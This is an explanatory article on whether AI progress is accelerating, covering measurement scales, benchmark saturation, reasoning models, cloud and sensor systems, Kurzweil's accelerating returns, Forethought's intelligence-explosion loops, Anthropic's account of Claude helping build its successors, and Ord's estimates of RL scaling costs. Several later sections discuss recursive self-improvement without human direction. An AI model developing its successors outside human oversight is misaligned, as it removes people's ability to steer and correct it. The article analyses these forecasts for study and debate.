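# Is AI progress accelerating? Judging the pace of AI, cloud and sensor systems

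## What it means for AI progress to accelerate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as answering questions, writing code or spotting a pedestrian in a camera image. Most current systems rest on a model, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights. A computer tunes the weights over many examples until the outputs are useful. The largest models run in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that customers reach over the internet, or "cloud". Smaller ones run inside phones, cars and robots. Few people who follow the field doubt that these systems have improved in recent years, but there is disagreement about whether the improvement is speeding up. Part of that disagreement comes from using one word for several things.

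A system's level is how capable it is at a given date. The rate of progress is how much a stated measure of capability rises in a stated period, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. A headline about a model that passes a medical licensing exam reports a level, which is consistent with progress speeding up, holding steady or nearly ending. News that this year's model beats last year's shows only that the rate is above zero. A level takes one measurement, a rate takes two, and acceleration takes at least three. Because acceleration is a difference between differences, an error in any one measurement can be large enough to hide it.

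### One series, two scales

Every six months, someone tests a hypothetical system to find the longest task it can handle. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The results are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours.

| Test | Longest task | Gain in hours | Doublings since first test | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | – | 0 | – |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 2 | 1 |
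| Fourth | 8 hours | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, because each gain is twice the last, but it is steady when measured in doublings, because every gain is the same. The same growth appears as an upward-bending curve on a linear scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, and as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the best-known chart in the field has a logarithmic axis, so a straight line on it already means exponential growth.

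If the task length h starts at h₀ and has a constant doubling time T, then after time t it is h = h₀ × 2^(t/T). Its growth rate in hours is about 0.69 × h/T, which rises as h rises, while its growth rate in doublings is constant at 1/T. On the logarithmic scale, acceleration therefore means that the doubling time is shrinking.

Writers disagree about which of these to call acceleration. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, takes the logarithm of task lengths and looks for departures from a straight line, so the invented series would not count as acceleration by that test. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats exponential growth as explosive in itself, because each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined. In the table, the last step adds 4 hours, as much as all the growth from zero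 to the third test.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that capability has no natural unit, which makes it hard to choose a scale. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, because each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. Exam marks don't work this way. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better. According to the essay, tests can similarly rank models without measuring the gaps between them, and we need to know the size of those gaps to say how fast AI is progressing.

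Hours look more solid because they have a true zero and meaningful ratios. But if they measure capability directly, the last upgrade in the table was as big an advance as all the progress before it, which is hard to believe of a routine product release. Still, employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone who cares about economic value has some reason to count in hours. No data will settle which scale to use, but growth faster than exponential is the stronger claim because it shows up as acceleration on both.

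A series of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours grows by the same amount at each step, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might move from human-level to far superhuman ability, discusses this case and adds that limits typically pull growth rates down long before any such point, producing an S-shaped curve. An S-curve is steepest in the middle and then flattens, but it starts out almost exactly like an exponential, so forecasters can't easily tell the two apart from early data.

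Measurement error makes acceleration even harder to judge. If the true value for the fourth test in the table is 6 hours, the last two gains in hours are equal and progress in doublings has slowed. If it is 11 hours, progress has sped up on both scales.

### Benchmarks and saturation

Measurements of capability come mostly from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which testers score AI systems. Lee traces the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to astronomy. Random guessing earns 25%, which sets a floor. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. The best model scored 43.9% when the test was published in 2020. The leading score was 86.4% by 2023, and a 2025 model reached 90.2%. A plot of these scores would show a steep rise and then an abrupt slowdown, but the slowdown would be an artefact of the test's ceiling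 and would give no evidence either way about how fast the models improved.

Testers call a benchmark saturated when it is so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation: the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, the paper calls it stagnation, which may come from a weakness that current models share and may end when a new method arrives. Matching human performance does not by itself make a benchmark saturated or stagnant, because models can all beat people on a test and still differ measurably from one another.

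The saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance alone could produce. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the first gap divided by the second. It is near 1 when the top models are indistinguishable and near 0 when their scores are far apart. On a hypothetical test of 400 questions, with the best model at 92% and the fifth at 90%, the formula gives a chance gap of about 9 percentage points and an index of 0.95. With the fifth model at 70%, the index drops to 0.03. Because the formula treats the best observed score as the ceiling, the index can also be high when all the leading models do equally badly, so readers still need to check the scores.

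When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so nobody can draw a long trend line through them. The two main attempts to fix this are Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which estimates one score per model from many benchmarks, and the time horizon, which uses the time skilled humans take to do a task as a common unit (as the invented series did).

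### Training, use and reasoning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, images or sound and learns general patterns, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, one post-training method, the model makes attempts, a scoring procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, and the training process adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. People can score the answers, but an automatic check lets training run through huge numbers of attempts without waiting for a human. Automatic checks work well for code with tests and maths problems with known answers, but poorly for business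 plans or legal arguments.

Using a model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. The weights normally stay fixed while a customer asks a question or a car makes a trip, and those interactions change the model only if the developer records them and trains on them later.

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning immediately answers "a sugar cube" and then explains away the clues that don't fit. A reasoning model goes through the clues, considers a pencil and a candle, and then answers "a coffee bean". The extra steps require more computing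 each time the model is used, and more computing often produces a better answer. A reasoning model's performance therefore depends on how much computing its user is willing to pay for, and a comparison between two models can mislead if one used more.

Reasoning models also make it harder to separate the causes of progress. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, developers began to apply more reinforcement learning, spend more computing on each answer and train models to write out their steps. Each of these could have contributed to a change in the trend at that time.

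Most claims about AI acceleration concern frontier models that are already public. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. Laboratories usually have a better model than the public does. Companies use some models internally before releasing them, and outsiders know little about those models. If a laboratory improved its models at a steady rate but cut the delay before release from twelve months to three, the public would see a burst of progress even though the pace inside the laboratory had not changed. Customers use these models through systems, which combine one or more models with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and filters to models such as GPT-5.

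### The parts of a connected system

Many AI systems run on several machines. A driverless taxi, for example, uses every layer. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, which operates such taxis, explains what each sensor contributes. Lidar uses laser light to measure the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Computers in the car combine these signals and decide what to do.

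Networks connect the car to the rest of the system. *TriCloudEdge* (2026), a design for this general kind of system, has three layers: the devices themselves, nearby computers that filter and combine the devices' data, and the central cloud, which trains large models and stores data for the long term. Trained models and updates travel back down through the same layers. The middle layer exists partly to save money, since cloud providers tend to charge by the volume of data. Spreading the work out also reduces delay, which matters because a car cannot wait for a distant server before it brakes. *Navigating the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2025) notes that connected devices produce fast-growing amounts of data and that many of their uses need a response in real time.

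This is why the model in a device is rarely the best one its maker has. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then using their outputs to train smaller "student" models that fit, a method called distillation. Speed is also a constraint. According to Waymo, large models that handle both images and language help with unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but are too slow for real-time control. The company therefore pairs them with a faster component that does the moment-to-moment driving.

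Software flags poor driving in the records the fleet sends back, and engineers' tools generate better alternatives as training examples. The revised model has to pass tests in simulation and a safety review before Waymo sends it to the cars. Waymo also uses the simulator for reinforcement learning, rewarding or penalizing the model for how the virtual car behaves. This is Waymo's account of its own product, and it explains how the cycle works but not how much each round improves the model.

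A phone has the same layers, but the data it collects does not necessarily help train the model it runs. In 2026 Apple announced two models that run on its devices, alongside larger ones in data centres. One has 3 billion weights and the other has 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Apple trains the on-device models in the cloud and compresses them to suit the hardware, but it says it does not train on its users' private data or interactions. Whether to use such data is the company's decision, though the law sometimes decides it.

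The layers can also progress at different speeds. A device's chip, memory and battery limit the model it can run, and safety checks hold back vehicle updates, but neither necessarily slows progress on models in data centres. Evidence that progress in frontier models is accelerating therefore wouldn't show whether progress in cars is too.

### Where the two sides part

Some people expect AI progress to accelerate because better AI helps produce the data, computing capacity and research that go into AI, so progress speeds up as AI improves. Others think progress is steady, or that limits on data, money and energy will make it level off. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), for example, proposes an S-curve instead of an exponential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible and finds little expert consensus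 on which is most likely.

The two sides disagree about whether the available yardsticks measure capability or mainly the tests used to build them, and about whether machines that act in the physical world are keeping pace with models that work in text and code. They also disagree about what caused the speed-ups that some measures show, and about whether the next unit of data or computing will bring more or less improvement than the last.

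## The case that improvements compound

People who expect AI progress to accelerate usually point to feedback, in which better AI helps to make still better AI. If each improvement makes the next one easier, the pace should rise for as long as that stays true. People first made this argument about technology in general, extended it to robots and cloud services around 2010, and now apply it mainly to AI systems that do AI research.

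### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave the argument its best-known general form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treats technology as an evolutionary process in which people use the best methods from one stage to build the next. For example, engineers design new computers on existing ones, so faster computers help them build replacements sooner. He argues that spending creates a second feedback, because people spend more on improving a technology as it gets cheaper and more useful. He concludes that technology grows at least exponentially, and that the exponential growth rate is itself rising.

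Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The points curve upwards even on a logarithmic axis, which means the percentage growth rate was itself rising. The number of calculations doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year when he wrote. But the plot covers only the price of calculation, and Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone doesn't make a machine intelligent. He thought the most promising route to the software was to scan the human brain and copy its design, which is not how developers built today's models.

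A small model in the essay shows how the two feedbacks differ. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which gives exponential growth with a constant doubling time. He then lets N, the amount people spend on computing, grow exponentially, and has knowledge accumulate in proportion to N × V. Now the growth rate of W is proportional to N, so it climbs as budgets climb. (The formula he prints for this case has t² in the exponent, which understates what his own assumptions imply.)

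All the acceleration in this model comes from N, the level of spending. Kurzweil describes better computers leading to bigger budgets, but his equations make spending grow over time regardless of how good computers get. If spending levelled off, the model would produce ordinary exponential growth.

Exponential growth usually stops when a resource runs short, as when rabbits in a new habitat run out of food and space. Kurzweil agrees that any single method follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new method takes over as the old one reaches its limit, so successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end by 2019, with three-dimensional chips coming next. The four earlier transitions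 make a fifth more believable, but the argument doesn't guarantee that a replacement will be ready on time.

Kurzweil also applies the law to all of history. He writes in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* that the time between important events keeps getting shorter. The first cells took billions of years to develop, early humans took millions, and the World Wide Web took only a few. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. We get that figure if we count each whole decade at the rate reached at its end, but a smooth doubling gives about 15,000. The bigger problem is that a "year of progress" has no definition apart from his choice of important events.

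Critics say that Kurzweil chose the events to fit the curve. Anyone who counts the web as one milestone and the taming of fire as another will find that milestones are getting closer together. Kurzweil later replied by plotting fifteen of other people's lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and the events were still closer together towards the present. This answers the charge that he picked the events himself, but all fifteen lists could share a bias because their compilers knew the recent past in more detail than the Stone Age. His series on computers is stronger evidence because other people can check a machine's speed and price, though its 49 famous machines were also selected.

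### Machines that share what they learn

Kurzweil thought machines would have a great advantage over people because they can copy skills. A person who learns French can't copy that skill to someone else. Kurzweil's team spent years training a research computer to recognise speech, using thousands of hours of recordings, and anyone could then download the result in seconds.

James Kuffner, a roboticist then at Google, based a plan for robots on this idea. *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (Kuffner, 2010) describes a robot that sends a picture of an unfamiliar object to a data centre and gets back its name, a three-dimensional model, its mass and instructions for gripping it. The data centre would also do the heaviest computing, so the robot could carry a smaller processor and run longer on its battery. Kuffner told a conference that year that such robots would be "lighter, cheaper, and smarter",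 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots With Their Heads in the Clouds*. He also wanted a shared library of skills, which software would build by searching the recorded experience of every connected robot. He argued that the timing was right because mobile data connections had become more than 2,000 times faster in ten years.

Kevin Kelly, a writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that use itself drives improvement. "The more people that use the web, the more it learns", he wrote on the website Edge in 2009, adding that a web which knows more attracts more use and earns more money. His *Wired* article of October 2014 made the same claim about AI as a cloud service. *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (Durusau, 2014) quotes the passage. Kelly's example was Google, whose users taught its AI with billions of searches a day. In *How to Use Artificial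 Intelligence*, Kelly (2014) expected this feedback to leave only two or three major providers. His prediction concerns market share and could come true even if AI as a whole improved at a steady pace, because the leader only needs to improve faster than its rivals.

Gill Pratt, who had run a robotics competition for DARPA, the US military's research agency, brought these ideas together in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (2015). He compared robotics with a period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified very quickly, perhaps because some animals had evolved eyes. He thought that robots with shared experience and better learning software might diversify as quickly. In a passage quoted in Kling's *A Robot Cambrian Explosion*, he pointed out that people communicate at around 10 bits per second, while machines can exceed a billion. Robots could therefore pass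 on what they learn about 100 million times faster. A robot in a new situation would search an enormous store of other robots' memories for a similar one.

The figure of 100 million describes transmission, and robots gather experience far more slowly. Each attempt by a robot learning to pick up cups takes seconds. Pratt also knew of an unsolved problem, which Afflictor gives as "generalizable knowledge representation": storing an experience in a form that a different robot can use somewhere else. He wrote that it was very hard to predict when, or whether, the explosion would come.

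Schmoller (2015), in *Robotics someone who ran DARPA's Robotics Challenge looks ahead*, lists the eight technical trends on which Pratt based his case. The list describes the five trends in computing, data storage and networks as exponential. It describes the other three only as "improvements": batteries, the power efficiency of electronics, and tools for designing and manufacturing mechanical parts. So even in his optimistic case for robots, Pratt assumed that their physical parts would advance more slowly than the computing behind them.

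Some of the sharing already worked at the time. When one of Google's self-driving cars learned to get through an intersection, all the others learned it too, according to Communications of the ACM. In a project called RoboBrain, a robot at Cornell University learned to lift small cups and place them on a table. MIT Technology Review's *Robots That Teach Each Other* (2016) describes how researchers at Brown University downloaded what the Cornell robot had learned and used it to train a robot with a different body. Ashutosh Saxena, one of the researchers behind RoboBrain, predicted "an explosion in the ability of robots" within five to ten years, or by 2026 at the latest.

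Sharing experience lets a fleet learn faster than a single machine, but it doesn't make the fleet's learning speed up over time. A thousand connected cars gather a thousand times as much experience in a day as one car does, and they gather the same amount the next day. Their learning speeds up only if the fleet grows or each day's experience becomes more useful. For the fleet's growth to be part of a feedback loop, the cars' better driving has to cause it.

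### Three loops

In the data loop that Kuffner, Kelly and Pratt all had in mind, devices record what happens while people use them. Engineers select useful records and train the next model on them. If the new model works better, more people use the devices, and the devices record more. The loop stops if any step fails. Apple stops it at the training step by choosing not to train on its users' private data. It stops at the last step when a taxi company improves its cars but isn't allowed to put more of them on the road. Even an unbroken loop may weaken, since a large fleet mostly records situations that its model can already handle.

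In the computing loop, better AI leads to more computing capacity, which developers use to train better AI. Better AI can bring in revenue that pays for chips, help engineers design better chips, or help them get more work out of the chips they have. Researchers often combine the number of chips and the work developers get out of each one into a single quantity, effective compute. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles without anyone buying a chip. Kurzweil's feedback through spending belongs to this loop, and it depends on customers and investors as much as on engineers.

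The research loop is the most direct of the three. AI writes code and runs experiments, so researchers find better methods sooner. Those methods produce better AI, which can do more of the research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed an extreme version, in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." The research loop could run much faster than the other two because it can operate inside one company with its existing chips, without new customers or factories.

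### When a loop produces acceleration

The usual way to model all three loops is with one equation:

dA/dt = c·A^s

In the equation dA/dt = c·A^s, A is the capability of AI on some stated measure, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant c sets the overall speed, and the exponent s describes how strongly today's level affects the pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c·A^(s−1). If s is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's model without the rising budgets. As A rises, the growth rate rises if s is above 1 and falls if s is below 1.

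Small differences in s add up. The table shows what happens by the time A has risen tenfold.

| Exponent s | Growth rate compared with the start | Time for a doubling that first took 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 times | 19 months |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times | 7.6 months |

At s = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If nothing limited this hyperbolic growth, infinitely many doublings would happen in less than eight years. At s = 0.8, growth never stops, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

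These cases would be hard to tell apart from early data, because after one doubling the growth rate is only 15% higher than at the start if s = 1.2, and 13% lower if s = 0.8.

Two effects determine s. It rises as better AI does more of the work of improving AI, and it falls as the easiest improvements are used up and the remaining ones become harder to find. Because of the second effect, a loop can exist without producing acceleration.

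Suppose AI does all the research on AI, and each doubling of the total amount of research ever done makes AI 1.5 times as productive. Each doubling requires twice as much new work as the last, so AI that is only 1.5 times as productive needs about a third longer to finish it. Better AI is still producing better AI, but the loop is slowing down. If each doubling instead made AI three times as productive, the next would take a third less time.

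A feedback loop can also look like acceleration for a while without being one. If a laboratory hands its programming to an AI system that works faster than its staff, the pace of progress jumps, and three measurements taken around the jump would show a rising rate. The exponent can be determined only afterwards, when the pace either keeps rising or falls back.

The exponent s also depends on the choice of scale. Effective compute has a natural unit, so s has a definite value when progress is measured that way. But if a test score rises ten points for every tenfold rise in effective compute, exponential growth in compute produces a steady gain in points. The same loop would have an exponent of 1 measured in effective compute and 0 measured in test points.

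### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, separates the feedback loops by the kind of work AI would take over. AI could improve software, including training methods and the data that AI systems generate for training. It could improve chip technology, meaning the research behind better chips and the machines that make them. Or AI and robots could produce more chips, which involves mining, construction and running the factories. The table gives their rough estimates. The chances assume that AI has fully automated the work and that no obstacle, such as regulation or war, gets in the way.

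| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible rise in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new designs into production | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

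The loops with longer delays are also more likely to accelerate. The software loop could be the fastest, but it is the least certain to accelerate because it depends on a continuing supply of discoveries. Chip production has the simplest argument for acceleration. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which puts s at 1. If the robots also improve their own design even slightly, s rises above 1. This argument assumes that raw materials don't become much harder to extract and that robots can do every physical job in the supply chain. The authors note that robotics has been a relatively slow area of AI.

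For software, Forethought asks how many times output doubles when research input doubles. Progress accelerates only if this number, r, is above 1, for the reason in the example above. Epoch AI's estimates of r for several areas of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates r at 1.2 for human-style thinking work, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

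If AI does all the research, in proportion to its capability, and r applies to the total research done so far, then the exponent in the growth equation is s = 2 − 1/r. The central estimate of r, 1.2, gives an s of about 1.17, which is a slight acceleration. The top of the range gives about 1.7, an explosion, and the bottom gives −0.5, at which progress would slow down even in absolute terms. This range is too wide to settle whether software feedback alone would accelerate progress, and the paper's 50% estimate reflects that uncertainty.

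The loops also reinforce one another. Suppose a doubling of research input yields 0.7 doublings of effective compute through software and another 0.7 through better chips. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they yield 1.4 doublings, which passes the threshold for acceleration. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the chance of acceleration to about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and to about 90% for all three loops. These percentages are Forethought's judgements, based on historical data from a period when people did the research, and they assume that the same relationship between research input and progress would hold when AI did it.

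An intelligence explosion would therefore not have to be sudden. In the paper's gradual scenario, software and chip technology can't drive acceleration on their own, and progress starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace while factories are built. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then slows until chip technology and production take over. The rapid scenario has a much larger burst of software progress, which also shortens the delays in making chips. A slowdown lasting several years would be consistent with the gradual and bumpy scenarios, so it wouldn't refute the case for eventual acceleration. A burst of progress now wouldn't show that rapid progress will last, because the bumpy scenario also includes a burst followed by a slowdown.

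### The claim that the research loop has begun

The strongest claims about the present come from the companies that make frontier models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company uses its Claude models to develop their successors. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, and it can run an experiment once someone has specified the goal. People still choose most of the goals, and the company says Claude remains much weaker at choosing them.

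Anthropic says the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to pick the right problems, because each person can steer far more work than before. Choosing the goals may be the part that matters, but Anthropic replies that big new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at.

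This conclusion is stronger than the argument behind it. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. It estimates that setting research directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5% and AI did everything else instantly, research would go 20 times faster. That gain would be enormous, and progress would look like it was accelerating on the way there, but research couldn't get any faster unless AI set the directions too. Anthropic has already run into a milder version of this limit, because Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

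Anthropic considers three futures. The trend could stall, because judgement doesn't improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. AI could automate most of the work while people keep setting directions, which is where Anthropic thinks things are heading. Or AI could develop its own successors without people, a process called recursive self-improvement. The pace would then depend on how much computing the AI had and how efficiently it used it, so even a complete research loop would need the computing loop. Anthropic expects robotics to follow soon afterwards, but offers no measurements of robots to support this. It also accepts that more intelligence can't reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades until those decades have passed.

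Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further three months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He is claiming both that progress has sped up and why, and the two claims need separate evidence. Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for rapid progress, although Amodei is arguing that companies should slow down. According to findings quoted by the blogger Zvi, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with AI-assisted research as the likely main cause.

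Amodei has since proposed speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the offer absurdly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). With a training cycle of about three months, the wait adds at most 15% to each cycle, and Anthropic can keep using older models for the research in the meantime. The wait would matter more if the cycle shrank to a few weeks, because no model could help build its successor until two weeks after its training ended.

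## The case that progress is steady or held back

People who doubt that AI progress will keep speeding up give three main reasons. Some think the faster pace since 2024 came from a change in training methods that developers can't repeat cheaply. Others expect AI research to become harder as it advances, as research in many fields has. The third reason concerns impact rather than capability. However capable AI becomes, it changes the world only as fast as organisations, rules and equipment allow, which could be true even if capability is accelerating.

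### Reinforcement learning from a small base

METR originally estimated that the time horizons of frontier models doubled about every seven months. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the doubling time was closer to three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Much of that period coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

The reinforcement learning behind these models at first used a tiny share of computing budgets, so developers could multiply it many times without increasing those budgets much. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If this explains the speed-up, the doubling time should drift back towards seven months in 2026 or 2027.

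If progress returned to its old pace after two years at the faster one, models would stay two years ahead of the old trend, but their lead would stop growing. Two years at the faster pace give almost seven doublings in time horizon, against about three and a half at the slower pace, so time horizons would be about ten times as long as on the old trend.

A reasoning model can beat its predecessor by reasoning better at the same length or by reasoning for longer. The most detailed attempt to separate the two is *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes it was built from. For each of three tests, he plotted a line of the newer model's score against how much it wrote. The older model's score fell slightly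 below the line, and that gap is the gain from better reasoning at equal length. The rest of the gain came from writing up to 30 times as much.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

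The split matters because a developer pays for training once, but someone pays for longer reasoning every time the model answers. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier credited training with about half of the improvement, based on how well the reasoning model did with its thinking switched off. Ord points out that even then it wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of that half also came from longer output. His figures cover only one model, though, and the division is partly artificial because the model learned to use longer reasoning through reinforcement learning.

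*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the gains from further training using two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The charts show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much computing power per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's training curve for a later model, o3, fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

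As a rule of thumb, matching the gain from k times as much computing per answer takes about k² times as much reinforcement learning. Part of the reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. Pre-training corrects the model's prediction at every fragment of text, while reinforcement learning may give a single score for a long piece of work. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as pre-training.

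Developers could improve models through reinforcement learning with little extra computing while it was a small part of training. If it starts at 1% of the computing used for pre-training and developers increase it tenfold each time, it matches pre-training after two increases.

| Reinforcement learning, as a multiple of pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Growth in the total from the last tenfold increase |
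|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises test scores by the same number of points, the increase in total training compute needed for that gain goes from 9% to ninefold. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't far behind. He estimated that an advance as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five new data centres as large as the one that trained it. He expected room for one more tenfold increase after GPT-5, and then "the end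 of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

### Disputes over cost and timing

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the factor of 10,000. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the o1 charts, so the estimate depends on slopes read from a few points. Returns also depend on the training method. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was a small part of the cost, so there was probably room for improvement.

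The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens, the text fragments that models read and write, to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do as well, and the cost had fallen about threefold. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs fall five- to tenfold each year. At the upper end of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. The true fall may be slower, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. Cheaper access to existing abilities also doesn't guarantee that new ones will keep arriving at the same pace.

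Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). A model uses more computing on a ten-hour job than on a one-hour job, but a person would also charge more for the longer job. Costs can keep growing this way as long as AI's cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost. If the fraction keeps rising, people eventually become cheaper. Greenblatt suspects that most gains in 2025 came without much increase in the fraction, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the distinction with invented numbers, so they aren't evidence of which kind of growth took place.

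Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), had already tried to measure a fraction very close to this one. Using a METR chart, he divided the cost of running a model on a task by the hours a person would need to do it. At their most economical, Grok 4 cost $0.40 and o3 about $40 per hour of human work, compared with about $120 for the chart's human software engineers. Costs rose steeply as models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, half of which it failed.

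Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which led Ord to conclude that unsustainable spending on computing accounts for part of METR's trend. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers only a few models, and its prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that could be several times too high. He also hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date, which would settle his disagreement with Greenblatt. AI is getting more expensive relative to people if the cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability doubles faster than the time horizon, but not if both double at the same rate.

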